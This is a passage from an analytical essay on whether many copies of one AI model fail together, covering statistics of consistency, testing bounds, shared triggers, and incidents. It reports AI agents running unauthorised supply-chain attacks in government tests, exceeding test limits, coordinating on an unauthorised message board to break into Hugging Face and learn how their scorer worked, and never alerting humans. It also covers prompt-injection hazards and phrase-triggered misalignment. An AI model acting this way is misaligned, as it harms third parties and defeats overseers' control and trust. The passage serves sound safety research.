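$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, so a task with four successes and one failure scores 0.36, and one with three successes and two failures scores 0.04.

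They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2026. The tasks were 165 general assistant problems, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service cases. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Using only five runs makes an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time purely by chance would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Some of the variation may have come from outside the models, such as from web pages or simulated customers that changed between runs.

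So two copies with the same instructions will often have different outcomes on tasks like these. The measure is less informative about rare faults because shared successes dominate it. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of a random slip on every task has a true consistency of 0.96.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that always fails on the same known tasks to one with equal accuracy that fails unpredictably, since engineers can debug the first or keep it away from those tasks. The choice is less clear for a company running many copies. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success at every task. A thousand copies of the first agent would all fail at the same 40% of tasks. About 400 copies of the second would fail at any given task, but a majority vote would almost always be right. The predictable agent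 is safer if the company knows which tasks to avoid, and the random one is safer if it doesn't but can take a vote.

Repeated attempts help less when something in the situation misleads the model. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added four hazards to tasks in simulated apps: a message from someone other than the user asking to change the task, an instruction hidden in a record, a request to alter an unrelated app, and an error message that leaves it unclear whether an action went through. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 92.5% of the tasks without hazards and 29.5% with every applicable hazard added. Given four attempts at each hazardous task, it completed 44.0% of them at least once.

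If the model had had the same 29.5% chance of success on every hazardous task, it would have completed 75% of them at least once in four attempts. Instead, it completed about 17% of the tasks on all four attempts and another 27% on some of them, and failed the remaining 56% every time. Its results varied between attempts on only about a quarter of the tasks, whereas equal chances would imply three-quarters. Of the 13 models given four attempts, 12 did worse with hazards, even counting the best of the four, than in a single attempt without them. Lia and Dipta designed the hazards themselves, so the rates would differ with other hazards, but they compared the same tasks with and without hazards, so ordinary difficulty cannot explain the drop.

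### Attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come closer to the harmful dispositions at issue. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) reports work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave the model simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be accessible. The instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack. A supply-chain attack places malicious code in software that the target uses. In these tests, that software was open-source projects outside the permitted networks. Other AI models simulated the responses of every system, so no real project was at risk.

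According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which Souly and colleagues tested on fewer scenarios.

The 29.2% is an average over many scenarios, each run five times. It could mean that Astra had about a 29% chance of attacking in every scenario, or that it always attacked in 29% of scenarios and never in the others. The truth appears to be somewhere in between. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%). If all five runs of each scenario had ended the same way, the total would be a multiple of five, so at least one scenario had mixed results. But 52% is also well above 29.2%, which suggests that Astra's propensity to attack differed between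 scenarios.

Astra's sampling was only one source of the mixed results. The model that simulated the other systems also varied its responses, so Astra could face different situations in two runs that began identically. Many runs also ended when Astra failed to solve a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain a disposable email address. These runs count as having no completed attack, although Astra had already begun one, so Souly and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound. Some of the apparent randomness was in whether an attempt succeeded, and Astra may have attempted attacks more consistently than the completed attacks suggest.

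The propensity also depended heavily on the instructions, even though the weights were the same in every run. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" reduced completed attacks in the ten scenarios from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

The rates may not carry over to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, and Astra sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Souly and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their results. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The two organisations used different tests, so both findings could be correct.

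Sampling can also have almost no effect on the outcome. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes another AISI test, which permitted the models to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that reached the end, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had given the two Astra models more access than AISI intended, which may have made success more uniform. Chance could also have contributed, since a model with an 80% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. Still, GPT-6 Astra drew its tokens at random in both sets of tests, and its runs ended differently in the supply-chain scenarios but identically in the network test. How much outcomes vary therefore depends on the task as much as on the sampling.

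### Harms that need one failure and harms that need many

Whether randomness makes copies safer depends on how many failures it takes to cause harm. The table compares three workforces of a thousand, each with an expected total of 3 failures.

| Chance of | People hired separately, 0.3% failure rate | Copies, 1% chance of a fault that acts in 30% of runs | Copies, 0.3% chance of a fault that always acts |
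|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 95% | 1% | 0.3% |
| More than 20 failures | about 1 in 100 billion | 1% | 0.3% |
| At least 500 failures | practically zero | practically zero | 0.3% |

Randomness practically eliminates the chance that half the copies fail at once, so a system that goes wrong only if a majority of copies go wrong is much safer with the random fault. But the plant's emergency staff can handle only 20 failures, so randomness doesn't help them if it reduces 1,000 failures to 300. At the same expected number of failures, they are more likely to be overwhelmed on a given day with the random fault than with the consistent one.

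With many copies, the share that fail in a given condition will be very close to the propensity. If a thousand copies all meet a condition where the propensity is 30%, a harm that requires at least 20% of them to fail is nearly certain, and one that requires at least 40% is nearly impossible.

Randomness makes redundant checks more reliable, but much less so than independence would. Suppose the plant's three checkers are copies that have a 1% chance of sharing a fault, which makes each of them miss an error at random 30% of the time. All three then miss it about once in 3,700 cases, compared with once in 333 for a single checker. Three independent checkers with the same average error rate would all miss it about once in 37 million cases.

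Other harms need just one failure. A copy might publish a password, delete the only backup of a database, or send malicious code to a project that thousands of companies use. For these harms, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure in $n$ runs:

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If $p$, the chance that a run fails, is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over a thousand independent runs, 63% over 100,000, and 99.995% over a million. A million runs would produce about 10 failures on average, so a fault too rare to notice in ordinary use would almost certainly appear somewhere.

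Human operators with the same known error rate would produce just as many rare failures as the copies. The two groups differ again when nobody knows the copies' shared propensity to fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000 and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but a million runs will now produce either no failures or about 100. If one failure is enough to cause the harm, the risk is about 10%, whereas the harm would be nearly certain at a known rate of 1 in 100,000.

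An incident at AISI in July 2026 involved this kind of harm. During routine cyber testing, AISI found that agents had gone beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. AISI stopped every evaluation run within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

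## Whether different contexts restore independence

The valve example put every copy into condition C once, but a plant is unlikely to use its copies so evenly. One copy might run a night shift, another might handle maintenance records, and a third might have notes from an earlier fault in its memory. They receive different instructions and tools and meet different situations. If a disposition needs a trigger, meaning a feature of the context that activates it, only a few copies will meet that trigger on any given day. The copies' failures could then be as scattered as human operators' failures, even if the model always does the same thing in the same context.

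### Failure rates for programs that never vary

Software engineers have long relied on this idea. An ordinary program is deterministic, so a given input either always makes it fail or never does. Engineers can still give it a failure rate, because its inputs vary. They list the kinds of input that users will supply, with the probability of each, and call the list an operational profile, a term that John Musa of Bell Laboratories made popular in the early 1990s. If $Q(x)$ is the probability of input $x$, and $f(x)$ is 1 for inputs that make the program fail and 0 for the rest, then

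$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x Q(x)\,f(x)$$

An accounting program might spend 70% of its runs on invoices, 29.9% on payments and 0.1% on closing the books for the year. If it has a fault that makes it fail every time it closes the books, but at no other time, its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. That rate depends on both the program and how it is used. At an office that only closes other firms' books, the program would fail on every run, much as software that had worked on Ariane 4 failed on the first flight of Ariane 5.

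The profile gives the right average but no information about timing. If a thousand firms use the program and all close their books on 31 December, the failures will not arrive at a steady rate through the year.

The same reasoning applies to a model whose failure propensity in context $x$ is $p(x)$. If two copies receive contexts $X_1$ and $X_2$, and chance decides each run separately, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[p(X_1)\,p(X_2)] = m^2 + \mathrm{Cov}\big(p(X_1),\,p(X_2)\big), \qquad m = E[p(X)]$$

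When the contexts arise independently, the covariance is zero and the copies fail independently, even though their weights are identical. When both copies receive the same context, the covariance becomes a variance, and the formula matches the one Eckhardt and Lee derived for two programs running on the same input. So the reply is correct if the contexts are unrelated in the respects that affect whether the model fails. Other differences don't make the failures independent. For example, a thousand copies may work in different cities for different customers, but if a date triggers the failure, all of them will encounter that trigger on the same day.

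### Separate triggers and shared triggers

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model that always fails when it meets a certain trigger, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting it on any day. The expected number of failures is 10 a day, whether or not the copies meet the trigger independently. If they do, the daily number is nearly always between 3 and 20. If the trigger is a public event that reaches every copy, all 100,000 fail on about one day in 10,000 and none fail on the other days.

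| How the trigger arrives | Mean failures a day | Standard deviation | Copies that one event can reach | Chance of a year without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately to each copy | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | practically zero |
| To one site at a time (100 sites, 1,000 copies each) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3% |
| To all copies at once | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 96% |
| 99% separately, 1% to all at once | 10 | 100 | 100,000 | practically zero |

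The last row poses the biggest problem for relying on varied contexts. The company would see about ten scattered failures a day for as long as it kept records, and the counts would look like those of independent operators. The event that makes all 100,000 copies fail would occur about once every 2,700 years on average, yet it accounts for nearly all the variance in the counts. In practice, nobody could estimate its probability from the failure counts, so an analyst would have to think of the event in advance.

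Separate triggers also give early warning. At ten failures a day, the first one arrives within a few hours, and the company can then repair every copy, as Waymo did after the collisions with the towed pickup. If the trigger is a public event, the fleet has a 69% chance of running for ten years without a failure, but the first such event causes 100,000 failures at once.

The example so far assumes that the model has the disposition. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that training produced it. With separate triggers, the company has a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 3,650 a year. If 100,000 people did the work and one in a hundred had the same disposition, there would be about 37 failures a year, which is also the average for the copies. Varied contexts spread a faulty model's failures over time, but either all the copies have the disposition or none do. A public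 event would also affect the human workforce, but only the roughly 1,000 people with the disposition would fail.

The contexts of different copies can be correlated because the copies encounter the same event, depend on the same tools and data, or send one another messages. The model may also check for a particular condition and detect it in situations that otherwise have little in common.

### A power cut in San Francisco

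On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may request confirmation from a remote human helper when it is uncertain. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road and added to the congestion.

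Published counts of the stoppages differ. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a hearing notice from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), gives more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is probably a count of stops, because Waymo had only about 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. If all of those happened at dark signals, the cars stalled at roughly a fifth of those signals. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve a car by hand, and the stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes.

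Asking for help when unsure does little harm if cars become unsure at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that helpers can answer 200 requests an hour and that 800 cars normally send 100 an hour in total, so no car waits long. If all 800 ask within the same few minutes, the last one waits about four hours. These long waits would not have happened if the requests had been spread out, so the shared event caused failures rather than only making separate ones coincide.

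Human drivers met the same dark signals, and police had to direct traffic by hand, but the drivers did not all need an answer from the same small team before they could move. The cars also had more in common than their software. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which may have cut some cars off from their helpers. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later told the whole fleet to pull over and park, so some cars stopped because of that order. The counts do not separate these causes.

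Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). An operator can also keep its copies away from the shared event. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that after Waymo cars caused traffic backups during flooding in November 2026, the company suspended its San Francisco service before the next storms arrived. Suspending service in advance works for a forecast storm, but not for an earthquake or a substation fire.

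Only a few cars reach a construction zone at a time, so people have a chance to act between encounters. California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, and the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

### Shared tools and data

Copies that do different jobs may still consult the same database, search service or set of sensor readings. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, analyse groups of AI reviewers that vote on risky changes to computer systems, such as deleting a copy of a database. If $Z$ records whether a shared source is faulty and $F_i$ whether reviewer $i$ fails, then

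$$\mathrm{Cov}(F_i,F_j) = E[\mathrm{Cov}(F_i,F_j \mid Z)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[F_i \mid Z],\,E[F_j \mid Z]\big)$$

The first term is zero if the reviewers fail independently given the state of the source, but the second can still be large. Suppose three reviewers share a data feed that is wrong on 1% of days, and each approves a harmful change 90% of the time on those days and 0.1% of the time on other days. Each reviewer's overall error rate is about 1%. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in about one case in a million, but because they share the feed, all three are wrong in about 0.7% of cases.

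He and Yu propose measuring a group of reviewers by the smallest number of upstream faults that can reach enough of them to approve a change, instead of by the number of reviewers. If three of five reviewers must approve, and one outdated data feed reaches three of them, the measure is one. They prove that adding reviewers cannot raise it as long as three approvals are still enough. Using three different models does not help either if all three read the same feed. Three copies of one model with separate sources do better. If two of the three must approve, it takes two faults to reach enough of them, provided that the model itself has no fault. He and Yu support the scheme with proofs and simulations but do not test it on real models.

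Bara's experiment also showed that copies behaved almost like independent observers when each read a different memo. But many companies would find it cheaper to connect every copy to the same database, so copies of a model often share the same context too.

### Messages and conditions that a model looks for

When copies exchange messages, one copy's output becomes part of another's context. Suppose a failing copy's message causes an average of $R$ other copies to fail, each of those causes $R$ more on average, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of $1/(1-R)$ failures in total, including the first. With $R = 0.5$, the ten failures a day in the earlier example become 20, and with $R = 0.9$ they become 100. If $R$ is above 1, one failure may spread through much of the fleet. Messages therefore increase both the average number of failures and how much that number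 varies. By Smith and Watson's definition this is a cascade, not a common-cause failure, but shared weights make it more likely because a message that causes one copy to fail will probably do the same to the next.

Differences between contexts do least to make failures independent when the trigger is a condition that the model itself looks for. For example, a model might misuse its access only if it concluded that nobody would check its work. A copy in an accounts department could infer this from an audit calendar and a copy at a power plant from a staff rota, so both could meet the trigger even though their contexts have almost no text in common. An agent that can search files and ask questions may also find such evidence outside its original instructions, so the probability of meeting the trigger depends partly on what the agent does. The same applies to a model that behaves differently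 when it recognises a test.

In Christiano's scenario of a correlated automation failure, each system would watch separately for a crisis in which people could no longer correct it, so the systems could all act together without communicating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had given the agents an unrelated test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It later let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, study the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the following numbers.

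| Group | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Launched on the test | tens of thousands |
| Took part in an unauthorised message board | about 1,200 |
| Joined the attack | about 700 |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 |
| Of those 533, joined the attack quickly | over 90% |

Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of these tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. Many agents looked for another way to pass, usually because their task was impossible, and this led some of them to the board. Most of the agents that joined the attack appear to have done so to try to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the automated scorer worked.

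"Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so at most 6% of the agents reached the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. Over 90% of the agents already on the board when the attack began joined it, so the overall rate greatly understates how likely these models were to join in that situation. Out of 20,000 agents, some 6,000 to 8,000 would have had an impossible task, and most of those never took part in the board, so such a task was not enough by itself. The context that mattered was much narrower, and presumably also required enough time and access to find the other agents.

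These numbers are consistent with a context that selects a few copies, nearly all of which share a disposition. But the agents did not decide independently. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed an important step. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task but that its "peers" were doing it, so it should continue. Each agent that joined may have made the next more likely to join, as in the cascade above.

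Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents read the written reasoning of 100 agents and classify the reasons they gave for joining during the busiest hour. These included an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, but if the labels are right, most of the agents had a motive that came from their common task and mainly learned from the messages where to pursue it.

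The agents ran on more than one model. About 95% of the attackers used an internal research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main set of transcripts from the board, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from Sol. By those shares, roughly 665 of the internal model's agents (62%) and 35 of Sol's (29%) would have taken part in the attack. The two models may have behaved differently, but the percentages are too rough to be strong evidence of that, and Sol's agents may have been on the board at different times.

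The analysis included only agents that reached the board, so the 90% is a rate among agents that had already broken one rule. It would probably be lower for copies placed on the board at random. Nobody has published how many other agents had an impossible task and reported failure, or could have used the board but didn't.

Two footnotes further qualify it. The 533 are the agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board, so they had time to absorb its aims. Some of those who joined took part only briefly before turning to something else. Up to about 50 of the 533 did not join quickly, though they did not necessarily refuse. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using its illicit access but refrained from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human,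 but none did.

Ideas that agents reached without hearing them from one another are better evidence of a shared disposition. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had set up a similar one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the board, also about five hours apart. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been improvising such boards since at least May. However, the agents worked in similar surroundings with similar tools, which would also push different models towards the same idea.

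### One character or many

In the argument from copies, a model either has a harmful disposition or lacks it, so either all of its copies have it or none do. A language model can answer as a cautious engineer in one conversation and as a reckless one in the next, and some would say that it has no character of its own, only a large repertoire that varies in use with the context. If that is right, "all or none" is the wrong description, and a thousand copies in different contexts might be closer to a thousand different people.

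Research on the models' internal workings gives this some support. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., January 2026) found that several models can represent many characters and normally stay close to one, the helpful assistant their developers trained. Some conversations moved the models away from that character, especially those with emotionally vulnerable users or questions about the model's own nature. An operator could therefore start all copies with the same character and later find that some had drifted.

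In the notation used above, a repertoire of characters is a complicated function $p(x)$, and every copy still has the same function. What the repertoire changes is how many copies fail in a shared event. Let $s$ be the part of the context that the event supplies to everyone and $U$ the part that differs between copies. With many copies, the share that fails is close to

$$a(s) = E[p(s,U)]$$

If the private details decide which character responds, and 30% of copies happen to have a character that fails, a public event makes about 30,000 of the 100,000 copies fail. If the event overrides the details, nearly all of them fail. The reply therefore holds only if the variation comes from details that the copies do not share.

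Studies of the values models express have found both consistency and inconsistency. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that models' choices between pairs of outcomes were largely consistent with a single ranking, and more so in larger models. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan et al., 2025) found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed considerably with the format of the question, and that a model's position on some issues poorly predicted its position on others. The results are compatible if models have firm preferences on some matters and answer almost arbitrarily on the rest. Both studies relied mainly on choices and answers given in tests, which may differ from what an agent does with real tools.

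Evidence from actions is mixed as well. In AISI's simulated tests, a small change in context had a large effect: adding one sentence about what was out of scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' private contexts differed much more, with many different tasks and histories, yet nearly all of them joined the attack once they were on the board. Even as the attack continued, some agents showed scruples about particular actions. One asked the others for consent to email a researcher for access to data, and obeyed when another vetoed the email as social engineering.

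Real contexts may also vary less than assumed in the reply, because companies tend to give every copy the same instructions. If those instructions lack the sentence about scope, every copy is affected, and adding it improves them all at once. The details that do differ, such as a customer's name or the wording of a request, may matter least.

A model can also have two characters and still expose every copy to the same risk. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In one version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase was present, and the resulting model gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained it. Copies of such a model would seem harmless in nearly every context, but if they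 all had to read a document containing the phrase, the second character could appear in all of them on the same day.

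## What tests on one model can and cannot bound

Suppose a plant tests a model before letting a thousand copies of it operate the valves. It runs the model 10,000 times on simulated shifts and sees no failures. Those runs may cover 10,000 different tasks, or 100 tasks with 100 attempts at each, but they all test one model. The failure rate the plant can rule out depends on whether it wants to estimate failures on the same tasks, on new tasks, or by other models.

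A formula from Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separates the first two. If a test has $M$ randomly chosen tasks with $N$ runs of each, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the failure propensity $p$ between tasks, the measured failure rate has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat m) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{MN}$$

Running the same tasks more times shrinks only the second term. With enough runs, a tester could know the model's propensity on all 100 tasks almost exactly and still be unsure about a 101st. Extra runs also do not correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

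### The rule of three

The simplest case is a test in which every run is an independent draw from the situations the model will meet in service. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they had never seen in $n$ patients, when $n$ is above 30.

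For the plant, 10,000 runs without a failure give a bound of 3 in 10,000. If each of the thousand copies then does 10,000 runs, a failure rate at the bound would produce 3,000 failures in ten million runs. The bound means that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

A clean result, meaning a test with no failures, is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, compares how likely a clean result is under two failure rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. At rates of 1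 in 200,000 and 1 in 100,000, a clean result is almost equally likely, so it gives practically no reason to prefer the lower rate.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

If the 10,000 runs are 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, they are worth far fewer than 10,000 independent runs. Let $\rho$ be the intraclass correlation, here between two runs of the same task. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{MN}{1+(N-1)\rho} = \frac{10{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 198$$

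for a correlation of 0.5, and the rule of three then gives a bound of about 1.5%, fifty times as high as before.

For example, suppose the model fails half the time on 3% of all tasks and never fails on the rest. Its failure rate over all tasks is 1.5%. A random sample of 100 tasks has about a 5% chance of containing none of the bad ones, and repeating the tasks in such a sample will never produce a failure. The correction is an approximation, because the correlation alone does not determine how failure probabilities vary between tasks. If they followed a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound would be about 0.6%.

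A correlation of 0.5 seems realistic given the values measured so far. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on general assistant tasks and 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that require searching several documents. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item ten times, and the correlations on one benchmark were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

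These correlations describe ordinary mistakes, and the correlation for a rare harmful action could be quite different. The plant can't estimate that correlation from its own test, because a test without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster. The plant has to use a value from another source.

The effective sample size also has a ceiling. Repeated runs of one task never count as more than $1/\rho$ independent runs, however many there are. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the limit is 2 per task, so a hundred tasks never count as more than 200 independent runs. At temperature zero, where runs hardly vary, the limit is close to one per task. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios. Counting every repeated run as a separate observation would raise the sample to 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

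A tester with a fixed number of runs should usually spread them over more tasks rather than repeat each task more often. In a comparison by Mustahsan and colleagues, where differences between tasks account for most of the variance, using 400 runs on 100 tasks gave a standard error 68% lower than using them on ten tasks. Repeated runs still help find intermittent faults, which a single run of the right task may miss.

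### One model or a sample of models

Testers often want to draw conclusions about a kind of model, such as all models trained by a certain method. For that purpose, each model counts as one observation, no matter how many times they run it. The same limit applies to medical surveys that draw their patients from a few practices. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all the patients in a practice were identical, measuring more than one of them would have no advantage.

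Suppose testers examine ten independently trained models and find the harmful disposition in none of them. With so few observations, the approximation $3/n$ is too rough, and the exact formula gives

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

So up to 26% of models of that kind could have the disposition. *REIN* (2026) applies the same formula to a model that never answers a question correctly. Its success rate could still be as high as 31% after eight failed attempts, and 4.6% after 64.

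| What the testers have seen | What they want to bound | Independent observations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 10,000 tasks, one run each | That model's failure rate | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| One model, 100 tasks, 100 runs each, correlation 0.5 | That model's failure rate | about 198 | 1.5% |
| Ten models without the disposition | Share of such models that have it | 10 | 26% |
| One model without the disposition | Share of such models that have it | 1 | 95% |

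To support the valve example's figure of 1 faulty model in 100, a developer would need 299 independently trained models without the fault. The last two rows also assume that the tests always find the disposition when a model has it. If they find it only half the time, the bound for ten models doubles to 52%.

The plant may not need to know the share of faulty models, because it intends to run one model and cares only whether that one has the disposition. The share matters to an insurer that covers many plants with different models, or to a regulator that wants to approve a training method. It also matters to the plant as soon as the developer offers a replacement.

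### Updates and versions

Developers often replace or adjust their models, so testers have to decide when an updated model still counts as the one that passed. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose attaching test results to a deployment, meaning a model version with its surrounding software, tools, credentials and operating environment. They distinguish changes to any of these that void the evidence from those that require partial retesting and those that don't affect the claim.

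Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, likewise hold that evidence expires when the model, its source documents or its tools change. If a system changes itself as it learns from experience, they would treat each change it keeps as a new version that needs retesting.

These rules make sense because the failure propensity depends on both the weights and the context. A new tool gives the copies new ways to fail even though the weights are the same. But adding a tool does not produce a new model as the table defines one, and a small amount of extra training may not either. An update can therefore make the old results unreliable without producing an independent model.

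A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer has released ten versions in a row without the disposition, and every update has a 10% chance of settling the matter afresh, as a new training run would. Otherwise the new version simply inherits the old one's disposition or lack of it. If $s$ is the share of fresh draws that have the disposition, the chance that all ten versions lack it is

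$$(1-s)(1-0.1s)^9$$

This falls to 5% at $s \approx 0.88$. Ten such versions therefore give an upper bound of 88%, compared with 26% for ten independent models.

It is uncertain how independent model versions are of one another. In AISI's simulated supply-chain tests, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks far more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so one version's results would have predicted the next version's poorly. But two OpenAI models joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's models had been improvising message boards for months. Evidently, a tendency can persist across versions while its strength changes a great deal.

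### The advantages of testing one model

People are much harder to test than AI models. An operator who faced one simulated emergency every working day would need about 40 years to complete 10,000, and would learn from the earlier ones. A thousand copies of a model could do ten each in parallel, each starting from the same state. The result would apply to every copy in the same contexts, whereas testing one operator 10,000 times would provide little information about the other 999 operators.

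If the plant knows about condition C, it can remove most of the risk in the original valve example with one simulated run. A faulty model always sets the valve wrongly in that condition, so a model that passes once is not faulty, and the 1% chance of a thousand failures is gone. With human staff, the plant would have to test all thousand operators to find the ten or so with the wrong belief, and then test new recruits too. Even if the faulty model failed in only 30% of runs, ten runs in condition C would reveal the fault 97% of the time.

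One test that sharply separates dangerous models from safe ones can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. In an invented example from Kaur, a procedure draws out the harmful behaviour 90% of the time in a dangerous model and 10% of the time in a safe one. One clean result from it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark where the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, so a procedure can't be judged by its success rate against dangerous models alone.

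Engineers can also reproduce a model's output by keeping the weights, context, random numbers and arithmetic the same. They can then change one thing at a time to find the cause of a failure, much as AISI tested the effect of adding one sentence about scope to Astra's instructions. They can't do this with human operators, because nobody can return a person to the state he or she was in before an accident.

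A fleet of cars can collect evidence quickly. A thousand cars that each cover 100 miles a day drive a million miles in ten days, which would take one person a century at 10,000 miles a year. If none of the cars has a serious crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 serious crashes per million miles, provided that the miles can be treated as independent. This bound applies to every car with the same software on similar roads, whereas testing an individual driver could not provide a comparable bound for other drivers.

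However, the miles in real driving records are not quite independent. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, occasions when a test car left autonomous mode, from four companies' road tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Disengagements are not crashes, and most of these need not have involved any danger. Waymo's disengagement rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But the counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, the fall was indistinguishable from no change. The improvement at Cruise and Pony AI remained after the same correction.

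Repairing a fault is easier too, since one corrected program can reach every car, as in Waymo's recall after the towed-pickup collisions.

### Faulty updates

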